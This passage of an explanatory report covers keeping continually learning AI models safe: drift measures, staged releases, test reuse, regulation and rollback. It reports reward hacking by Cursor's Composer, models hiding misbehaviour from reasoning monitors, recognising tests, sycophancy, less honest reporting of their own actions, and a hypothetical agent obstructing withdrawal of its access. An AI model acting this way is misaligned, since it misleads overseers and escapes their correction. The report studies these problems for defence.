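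The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several attractors, or stable end states. Suppose that while CodeBot complies with few exploit requests, most of its feedback comes from careful programmers who correct its lapses, so its compliance settles back to 10%. Above 50%, many people looking for exploits start to arrive, and their approval pushes compliance towards 100%. Every simulation that starts near 10% will end near 10%, so evaluators won't see the other end state. If 300 simulations all end well, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar histories end badly, but they can't infer what would happen if an attacker deliberately pushed CodeBot past 50%.

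Testers can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging runs and discover another end state from one bad run, but no number of good runs rules out either. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy with weather and simpler learning systems, and present no case of a deployed language model behaving this way. They consider the severity of both problems an open empirical question.

They suggest several ways to make learning systems easier to forecast. The most relevant here is a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies of a model. The fixed anchor in the one-dimensional model does this. If two copies receive the same feedback, each step multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.12 after 20 steps. If the anchor is always the previous model, the gap never closes. Other suggestions are to stop a model from accumulating experience beyond the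 period that forecasts cover reliably, and to pause or reverse learning when its path becomes unpredictable. The model's built-in objectives also affect forecasting. Curiosity leads it to states that simulations would otherwise miss, but makes it harder to predict. Avoiding surprise makes it easier to predict, but simulations then miss more states.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that output filters are not enough, because a learning system may develop behaviours that the filters miss or catch too late. They agree that developers have a similar aim when they explore possible behaviours through fine-tuning and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but say those methods ignore what a particular copy experiences after release. In traditional online learning, they note, evaluators can test a system after every step because its tasks are well defined. They accept that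 there may be no design that avoids both chaos and multiple end states, but think only experiments can settle this. They think trajectory studies would also help with the agents that users already build, which nobody tested before release.

### Training against the measure, and recognising tests

A drift measure is informative because it usually changes along with the behaviour that matters, but training against the measure can break this link. Suppose a developer penalises KL divergence from the reference model on 1,000 fixed prompts. The measured divergence is still accurate for those prompts, but it no longer represents divergence on other prompts, because the penalty applies only to the fixed set. Similarly, if a developer penalises movement along a persona vector, the model can learn to represent the trait in another direction, which keeps the penalty low while the behaviour continues.

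Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model read the reasoning of a model in training, and the researchers penalised the trained model whenever the second model detected misbehaviour. The trained model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent. In work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, extra safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it stayed misaligned when it carried out tasks as an agent.

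Choosing between checkpoints by their scores has a similar but milder effect. If 20 checkpoints all diverge by 0.154 nats and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06 nats, the lowest estimate will be about 0.04 nats on average. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest estimate should measure it again with new samples, and keep some prompts and measures out of both training and selection.

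Any measure based on a model's answers, including KL estimated from test prompts, is less reliable if the model can recognise tests. Kaplan cites research showing that models often can, and that larger models are better at it. It is less clear how much this affects their behaviour. In Kaplan's own experiments, drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others, though Kaplan can't rule out an effect.

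Developers of an online learner can at least keep test conversations out of its training data and run tests on a copy with learning switched off, so that the tests don't teach the model what a test looks like. They can also estimate KL on real users' prompts. Another check is to adjust the model's activations during a test. Kaplan cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then used this method to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators without access to the weights could not do this.

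## Testing and releasing updates in stages

Measuring drift protects users only if a bad result stops a release. Under staged promotion, a developer decides in advance which tests an update must pass before anyone uses it and which results will keep it from reaching more people.

### From candidate to full release

Training on recent feedback produces a candidate, a new checkpoint that no user has tried yet. If CodeBot handles a million requests a day, its developer might test and release the candidate in the following sequence.

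| Stage | Share of requests | What the developer checks | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | None | Coding skill, refusals, KL divergence from the vetted checkpoint | Any result outside its limit |
| First trial | 1% for three days | Complaints, refusal rate, a sample of answers | One confirmed backdoor, or a refusal rate outside the agreed range |
| Wider trial | 10% for one day | The same, plus changes too small to show in the first trial | The same |
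| Full release | 100% | The same, for as long as the version is in use | The same, followed by a return to the previous version |

Offline tests come first because they put no users at risk and can include requests that are rare in normal use. Trials with users come next because no test set covers everything users do. In these trials, called A/B tests, software randomly assigns users to the candidate or the current version. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so a clear difference between their results probably comes from the model.

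A small trial can miss rare problems. To have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a problem that affects one request in N, a trial needs about 3N requests. A backdoor that appears in one answer in 10,000 would therefore need a trial of about 30,000 requests, or three days at 1% of CodeBot's traffic. The candidate would write about three backdoors in that time, compared with about 300 if everyone had received it at once. A five-hour trial at 1% would cover only about 2,100 requests, enough for a 95% chance of including a problem that affects one request in 700. Even if a backdoor appears during the trial, someone has to recognise it, and users can't be relied on to notice and report it.

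The developer should set the stopping conditions before seeing any results, since it is easy to find excuses for a candidate that does well on everything else. The trial should also pause if the monitoring software fails. Monitors can also become outdated. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint, so a monitor may later flag inputs that the system has learned to handle.

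Staged release also conflicts with fast learning. The sequence in the table takes four days, and a developer who trains every five hours would produce 19 more candidates in that time. The developer must either pause the learning or combine about 20 rounds of training in each release.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a real system that resembles CodeBot. Jackson and colleagues call its training method real-time reinforcement learning. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline in performance. The cycle takes about five hours, including the tests.

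Cursor has a technical reason to release updates quickly. Jackson and colleagues want feedback to come from the version they are training, or one close to it, because older feedback makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising a behaviour until it no longer improves the objective. During a 1% trial, 99% of the feedback would come from the older version.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Confirming gains of this size requires many conversations. Suppose 10% of conversations include a dissatisfied message and a new version reduces this share by 3.13%, to 9.69%. A developer needs about 112,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 1% of CodeBot's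 traffic, that would take 11 days. A single five-hour update probably changes much less, so a developer can usually confirm only the combined effect of many updates.

The tests that Cursor has described mostly measure whether Composer writes useful code quickly. According to notes on a 2025 talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Cursor built an internal benchmark from its own code and development work, aiming for a checkpoint that its developers would choose to use every day. Jackson and colleagues mention no tests of refusals or of security flaws in the code. They also don't state what share of users is included in a trial, whether new versions are compared with a fixed checkpoint, or what rule Cursor uses for returning to an earlier version. Cursor may well do more than it has published, but Composer can run commands on users' computers, so outsiders would need this information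 to judge how safe the process is.

### Two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward. One involved its tool calls, which it uses to read a file or run a command, for example. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples brought no negative reward.

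Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training therefore makes attempts less likely but does not penalize broken calls, so the share of broken calls grows. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an honest attempt has the higher average reward.

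The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward favoured asking them no matter how rarely Composer edited anything. Without intervention, its editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

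A standard A/B test might have counted this hack as an improvement. Suppose that out of 100 requested edits, 70 are easy and 30 are risky, and that users keep 95% of the easy edits and half of the risky ones. If the model attempts every edit, users keep 81.5% of them. If it asks a question instead of attempting each risky edit, users keep 95% of the edits it makes, but they end up with 15 fewer edits that they would have kept. Developers should therefore also monitor how often the model attempts the requested work.

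Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish their work reject hacks that a benchmark would accept. Each hack then works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls, which annoy users, but not for CodeBot's weakened refusals, because users who get their malware are satisfied and the people it harms are not in the trial. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

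### How test errors add up

A developer who releases an update every five hours releases 1,752 a year. If 1% of them are harmful and the tests catch 95% of those, the expected number that get through is

1,752 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9 a year.

If the misses are independent, there is a 58% chance of at least one in a year. To reduce the rate to one miss every ten years, the tests would have to catch 99.4% of harmful updates.

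False alarms would be much more common than misses. If the same tests wrongly reject 5% of harmless updates, they reject about 87 harmless updates a year and only 17 harmful ones, so five in six rejections are mistaken. Staff may then treat rejections as bad luck and rerun the tests. If every harmful update got three independent attempts, each would have a 14% chance of passing at least once, and the number that get through would rise from 0.9 to 2.5 a year.

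A developer that maintains more separate models will release more harmful updates at the same error rates. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. With 100 such versions, each updated every five hours, a developer would release about 88 harmful updates a year.

Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. If the tests include no requests for a certain kind of exploit, they will miss every update that makes CodeBot more willing to write it, and the same users will keep pushing CodeBot in that direction. A trial on real traffic helps most when it can detect problems that the offline tests miss, while running more tests of the same kind helps much less.

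A harmful update, once released, also affects later versions, because each new candidate starts from the current weights and inherits the flaw. Testing the candidate against the current version will not reveal the flaw, since both have it.

### Why tests need a fixed baseline

Suppose the vetted CodeBot handles 95% of test requests correctly, refusing the harmful ones and helping with the others. A release rule allows each update to score up to 0.2 percentage points lower than the version before it. After 50 updates, CodeBot may have lost 10 points without breaking the rule. At one update every five hours, this takes just over ten days.

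Losses this small are also nearly impossible to detect one at a time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer would need nearly 150,000 test requests for each version, compared with about 100 for a fall of 10 points. With 1,000 requests per version, a comparison with the vetted checkpoint would probably reveal the accumulated decline after about 13 updates, when it had reached 2.5 points.

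A developer can compare an update with both the latest version and the vetted checkpoint. It makes sense to compare the update's coding skill with the latest version's, because users would notice a decline. For refusals, the rule could be that no version may score more than 2 points below the vetted checkpoint on any type of harmful request.

A fixed baseline, like a fixed anchor, can hold back improvement. If the vetted version of CodeBot refused too many legitimate security questions, an update that corrected this would look less safe until someone approved a new baseline.

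### How test sets wear out

A test set becomes less informative each time a developer uses its results to decide what to do next. If a candidate fails and the developer adjusts the training until a new candidate passes, the adjustment may have fixed the general problem or only the answers to the requests in the test. After many such decisions, the test results have partly shaped the current model, so its score may be too high even though nobody has trained it on the test.

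A standard bound shows how much difference this can make. For N models and n test requests, all the measured scores are within

√[ln(2N/0.05) / (2n)]

of the true scores with 95% confidence, as long as the developer fixed the models before seeing any results. With 1,752 models and 10,000 requests, this comes to 2.4 percentage points.

When each result influences the next model, the bound has to cover every model the developer might have produced. With two possible results per test, a year of testing has 2^1,752 possible histories, and the bound grows to 25 points. If the tests reject only about 104 candidates a year, as in the earlier example, the bound is 14 points because there are fewer possible histories. These are worst cases, and real test sets probably become unreliable more slowly, but a good score on a heavily reused test is weaker evidence than it looks.

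Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The developer keeps two sets of test data, a working set for everyday use and a reserved set (the holdout) that only a program can read. For each question, the program compares the results on the two sets. It reports the working set's result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise reports the reserved set's result with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold for agreement. Because the developer learns little about the reserved set, it remains useful for many more decisions. However, the program can report only a limited number of large disagreements before the developer needs new data.

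A simpler remedy is to write new test requests regularly, which also helps if the old ones have leaked into the training data. New requests may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. The developer can solve this by running the vetted checkpoint on each new set of requests and comparing the updated model's score with the checkpoint's score on the same set.

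### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Regulators face a similar problem when they approve a product that will later change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one.

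The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, such as greater accuracy or support for more kinds of input. The maker should also state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they apply to all devices or only some. A change that is not in the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new application. The guidance is not legally binding.

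These conditions suit a device whose maker retrains it on new scans every few months and checks its accuracy against a set standard. They suit an open-ended learner like CodeBot much less, because its developer can't list what users will teach it. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices. It had, however, authorised change control plans for other devices.

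Regulators are still developing the rules. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after release. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. An international forum of regulators has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), as RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

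### The EU's rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the first assessment must also have covered these changes.

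CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, concludes that changes caused by online learning may qualify for the exception, but only within the limits set in the original risk assessment. On this reading, the baseline is fixed, so a provider could not get around the limits by making many small updates. But CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A very broad one could allow changes that nobody has examined closely.

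A planned update can also cause harm outside the system that changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk, and two others use the estimate to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds after the operation. The maker of the first system releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The risk scores now have a different meaning, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range for which their makers validated them. The warnings after surgery may get worse even though the update passed its own tests. Testing an update together with the systems that depend on it before release would help catch such problems.

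Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The legal status of live trials is less clear. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It sets out a procedure for running such tests on high-risk systems. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk, so it is uncertain when an A/B test of a new version triggers the Act's full obligations.

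The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's introductory text describes changes to another part of Article 43 but none to the exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Article 96* page, the Commission must also issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

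The FDA's rules and the EU's high-risk requirements would not normally apply to CodeBot, because a general coding assistant is not a medical device or one of the EU's listed high-risk uses. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the EU requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear when a system that changes a little every five hours would meet that threshold.

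## Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

When a harmful update passes its tests and reaches users, the developer can replace it with an earlier checkpoint. This restores the old weights exactly but doesn't undo what the model did in the meantime. Rolling back works only if the developer has kept the right version and everything that version needs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which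 had kept sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check.

Offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the good results and released the update.

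| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The full rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, but not yet for paid users |

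*ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (MacRumors, 2025) describes an update that OpenAI withdrew because ChatGPT was flattering users too much. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and some of them had the update for about five days. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later committed to blocking releases over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

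This was an easy case for rollback. The flattery was so obvious that people mocked it on social media, and it came from a single update, and the version just before that was acceptable. CodeBot's refusals, however, would weaken over many updates, and few people would complain.

### Later withdrawals

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

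Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't fix problems that come from outside the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, none of them to the weights, that made its coding agent worse. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, on 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and on 16 April it added an instruction to write briefly. It reversed or fixed these changes after 34, 15 and 4 days respectively. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble telling them from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

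A developer can also withdraw a model before anyone outside the company depends on it. In September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and other outlets reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026), the model had become less reliably honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

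### What the developer has to keep

In Pacchiardi and colleagues' formal description, a learning system's state can include its memories, past inputs and outputs, and other settings as well as its weights. A rollback that replaces only the weights can leave the system with an untested combination of old and new parts.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Weights, including any adapters | They determine how the old version responds |
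| Optimiser state | It lets training resume from the same point |
| Memory, with the version that wrote each note | The old model would otherwise read the faulty version's notes |
| System prompt, tools and software settings | The old model may behave differently with newer ones |
| Training data in order, rewards and training settings | They help the developer find the cause and repeat good updates |
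| A log of which version gave each response | It shows whom the fault affected and which outputs to keep out of training |

The optimiser state matters because AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. If the developer restores the weights but keeps the newer averages, the next few steps will partly continue in the abandoned direction. At a common setting, 35% of the old gradient average remains after ten steps.

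For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights every five hours takes about 28 terabytes a year. Also saving both averages, at four bytes per number, raises this to 140 terabytes. If only a rank-1 adapter changes, a year of adapter weights takes about 10 gigabytes. A developer could save space by keeping every recent version but only one per week from earlier months, though this would make the choice of an older rollback point less exact.

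### Choosing the version to restore

The last checkpoint saved before a fault is noticed may already have that fault. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins unusually often. It first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier.

Once the developer knows what to look for, they can write a test for it and run it on saved checkpoints. If every version after the first bad one is also bad, they can test the middle version, discard half the range and repeat. Eleven tests are enough to search a year of updates made every five hours. But if each test has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the eleven will, so it makes sense to retest the versions around the apparent first bad one.

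A gradual change has no clear starting point. Suppose CodeBot initially complies with the borderline request 10% of the time, each update raises that rate by a step of 0.001 nats, and an alarm goes off at the twelfth update, when the rate passes 30%. The version from the eleventh update still complies 29% of the time. If the developer will accept no more than 15%, they have to return to the version from the third update and lose the nine updates since. Returning to the vetted checkpoint would be safer but would lose all twelve. The developer should also test any old version with the current software before restoring it, because the tools and prompts around it may have changed.

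### What a rollback leaves behind

If an updated CodeBot wrote 100 backdoors a day, five days of use would leave about 500 in customers' programs. Restoring the earlier version would prevent new ones, but somebody would still have to find and remove the 500.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an agent's action reversible if the software running the agent can restore the previous state without outside help. Changes to a database are often reversible, but sending an email, posting in public or deleting a file from somebody else's server is not. The paper proposes software that holds reversible changes in a buffer until it has checked them, and sends irreversible actions through a separate procedure. A developer could restrict a newly updated model to reversible actions during its trial, which would make a rollback much more complete.

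Released data also cannot be recalled, and even working out what happened can take a long time. OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity two months after disclosing that they had accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026).

Notes in memory can carry a fault back into the restored model. Zhao and colleagues found that notes can make an agent less safe even when its weights don't change. OpenAI also saw cases where users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier date would delete notes that users want, so it is better to label each note with the model version that wrote it and review only the suspect ones.

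Before a rollback, other models may already have learned from the faulty version's outputs. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from a reward for its "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI says that reusing model outputs as training examples can then reinforce a habit, and it found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data. Restoring an older model would have left that data unchanged.

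Switching versions can itself upset people. Boles (2026) writes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when the companion's personality changes. A rollback is a second change for anyone who has got used to the new version.

### Removing a single update

Suppose the developer discovers that update 100 of 140 was harmful. Going back to version 99 also discards the 40 later updates. The developer could repeat those updates from version 99, but their data came from conversations with versions that already had the fault. Users would have responded differently to a CodeBot without the fault, so the developer may also need to discard some of the feedback.

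Subtracting the change that update 100 made to the weights, a method called task arithmetic, would be quicker. But Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, proves that it generally fails once later training has altered the update's effect.

Suppose a model has two weights, both zero, and an unwanted update changes them to (1, 0). Later training then halves the first weight, adds 0.3 times its old value to the second, and adds (0.2, 0.4) from the new data. The result is (0.7, 0.7). Without the unwanted update, it would have been (0.2, 0.4). Subtracting (1, 0) from the final weights gives (−0.3, 0.7), which is as far from (0.2, 0.4) as the final weights were. Subtracting half the update gives (0.2, 0.7). No other multiple of the update gets closer, but the second weight is still wrong.

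In general, let θ be the weights before the unwanted update, Δ the change it made, and T the later training, seen as a function from starting weights to final weights. The current model is T(θ + Δ) and the target is T(θ). For a small update,

T(θ + Δ) ≈ T(θ) + DT · Δ,

where the matrix DT records how much each final weight responds to a small change in each starting weight. The developer should therefore subtract DT · Δ, not Δ.

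Sweeney estimates this quantity by repeating the later training from θ − Δ, with the same data in the same order:

DT · Δ ≈ ½ · [T(θ + Δ) − T(θ − Δ)].

In the example, training from (−1, 0) ends at (−0.3, 0.1). Half the difference from the current model is (0.5, 0.3), and subtracting it gives the target exactly because the example is linear. In a real network, correcting with the true DT · Δ leaves an error that shrinks with the square of the update's size, and estimating DT · Δ adds a smaller error.

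The "process sidecar" is the difference between DT · Δ and Δ. Sweeney subtracts a multiple of Δ and a separate multiple of the sidecar, trying 24 combinations. Sweeney rejects any combination that, in tests, leaves the unwanted knowledge too easy to detect or damages skills or refusals too much, then chooses the remaining one with the strongest refusals.

To test the method, Sweeney used adapters to teach models 64 made-up secret codes, then trained the models to refuse questions about the projects the codes belonged to. The aim was to remove the codes and keep the refusals. Sweeney measured refusal strength on a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is a model that had the same safety training but never learned the codes. The table shows how much higher the sidecar method scored than plain subtraction.

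| Model | First trials | Repeat with new data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.28 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.35 |

The sidecar method beat subtraction in all 141 trials. In the three small models, both methods left the codes almost impossible to tell from decoys, so the sidecar method did not get its stronger refusals by forgetting less. Training the models directly to make the codes less likely did far more damage. Across the settings tested on the two smaller Qwen models, it scored from −15 to −55, meaning that refusals weakened by 15 to 55 times the gap between the unedited model and the target.

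The explanation of why subtraction fails may be more useful to developers than the method. The extra training run starts from θ − Δ, but a run of the same length from θ would produce the target directly. Sweeney edits the current model rather than retraining it to preserve features that come from its particular training history, which a retrained model would not share. A developer with all the records that the sidecar needs could usually repeat the training instead, and leave out several bad updates at once.

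The experiments also removed only one block of learning, after one later stage of training, whereas CodeBot would have 40 later updates. The open problems Sweeney lists are removing several sources, repeated safety training and deliberate attempts to recover the secrets. If the unwanted learning is in its own adapter and nothing later builds on it, the developer can avoid these problems by switching the adapter off.

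### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger restores an earlier version of the model when a measurement crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to decide. This can shorten an incident considerably, but monitoring more measurements raises the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a monitor checks 20 measures of CodeBot's behaviour every hour and triggers a rollback if any result is more than three standard errors worse than normal. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, a harmless model will trigger about 237 false alarms a year. Raising the limit to four standard errors would reduce that to between five and six a year, and raising it to five standard errors would reduce it to about one every 20 years. But a higher limit makes real problems harder to detect. A given decline needs about 1.8 times as much data to reach a limit of four standard errors as it does to reach a limit of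 three.

The best limit depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm from leaving a bad version in use while staff investigate, and F the cost of an unnecessary rollback. Rolling back immediately is better when

p · H > (1 − p) · F.

If H is 50 times F, this is true whenever p is above about 2%, so the developer should accept many false alarms. The developer can reduce F by saving the suspect version, pausing its training and switching users back to it if the alarm proves false. Without these precautions, each false alarm could discard useful learning and might tempt staff to turn off the trigger.

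A rollback trigger detects only problems that affect what it measures. A trigger based on users' ratings would probably have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o in use, since the trial users liked it. The trigger should also block the faulty version from returning. OpenAI once ended an outage by rolling back a faulty software configuration, but a bug in the deployment system prevented it from properly blocking that configuration. An automated deployment then applied the configuration again and caused a second outage. Something similar can happen with an online learner if its training software keeps running during the rollback, because the next scheduled release may be trained from the version that the developer has just withdrawn.

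### Why the same drift comes back

A rollback doesn't change the users' feedback or the reward, so the same drift starts again. In the CodeBot example, compliance passes 30% after 12 updates, or two and a half days at one update every five hours. A trigger that restored the vetted checkpoint each time would fire about 146 times a year. This would keep compliance from rising much above 30%, but each rollback would also erase everything else CodeBot had learned since that checkpoint.

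The developer therefore has to fix the cause before learning resumes. To stop the goblin mentions, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered them out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. Such an instruction can limit the behaviour while the developer works on the training, but the habit remains in the weights.

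## Whether bounded updates prevent goal change or only slow it

The case for saying that limits on updates prevent a change of goal rests on three premises:

1. The vetted checkpoint has acceptable goals.
2. Every later model stays within a set distance of that checkpoint.
3. Every model within that distance has acceptable goals.

If all three are true, the model's goals stay acceptable however long it keeps learning. If any of them is false, the limits may still slow a change in its goals, but they don't always.

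### Goals that testing missed

Testers infer a model's goals from its behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose CodeBot always admits when it can't finish a task. It may do so because its developer wants honesty, or because the grader (the program or model that scores its answers during training) gives honest answers high scores. As long as the grader rewards honesty, CodeBot gives the same answers in either case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and warns that such a model can score well on alignment tests and still behave badly where nobody is grading it or the grader makes mistakes.

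A distance limit keeps CodeBot close to the vetted checkpoint, whichever of these goals the checkpoint has. Learning can also bring out a tendency that tests would almost never have shown. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports a planted behaviour that rose from at most 0.2% of cases to between 40% and 98% during ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Keeping every later model within the distance

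A KL budget measured from the vetted checkpoint keeps later models within a set distance of it, as long as the developer enforces the budget. A KL penalty with a fixed anchor also limits the total drift, but the limit depends on the reward. Rate limits and moving anchors don't limit the total drift, because small steps in one direction add up.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) shows this in an experiment. The researchers edited a reward model to give higher scores to two kinds of formatting, trained with it for 400 steps at three penalty strengths, and compared the results with control runs. The formatting at first became more common at about the same speed under all three penalties, then levelled off sooner and at a lower level when the penalty was stronger. Doubling the penalty reduced the final shift by about 27%, whereas at the theoretical optimum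 it would have halved the shift. The researchers suspect that the training procedure itself also limits the shift.

A fixed penalty therefore limits how far a model drifts rather than how fast. A developer can't judge the penalty's strength from the first few updates, because models with weak and strong anchors start to drift at the same rate.

### Whether nearby models share the checkpoint's goals

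For nearby models to have acceptable goals, behaviour must change smoothly with distance, and the developer must measure that distance in the situations where a goal would show. KL divergence meets the first requirement quite well. At 0.01 nats, the frequency of any kind of response can change by at most seven percentage points, on average over the measured prompts.

The second requirement is much harder to meet, because some goals affect behaviour only in rare situations, and averaging over many prompts hides the effect. Suppose CodeBot now has the goal of keeping its access to customers' systems. This changes its behaviour only when somebody is about to withdraw that access, which happens in one request in 50,000. In those requests, the vetted checkpoint obstructs the withdrawal one time in 1,000, while the updated CodeBot always does. If the developer compares the two models on 10,000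 randomly chosen requests, there is an 82% chance that none of them involves a withdrawal. In deployment, at a million requests a day, the situation comes up about 20 times a day.

A developer who thinks of this situation can write tests for it. Reward-seeking is harder to test for, because it may not change the model's answers to any of the developer's prompts. A CodeBot that is honest for its developer's sake and one that is honest for the grader's sake can be at distance zero from each other on every prompt where the grader rewards honesty. Their answers differ only when they come to believe that the grader rewards something else.

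### A training run that moved towards its grader

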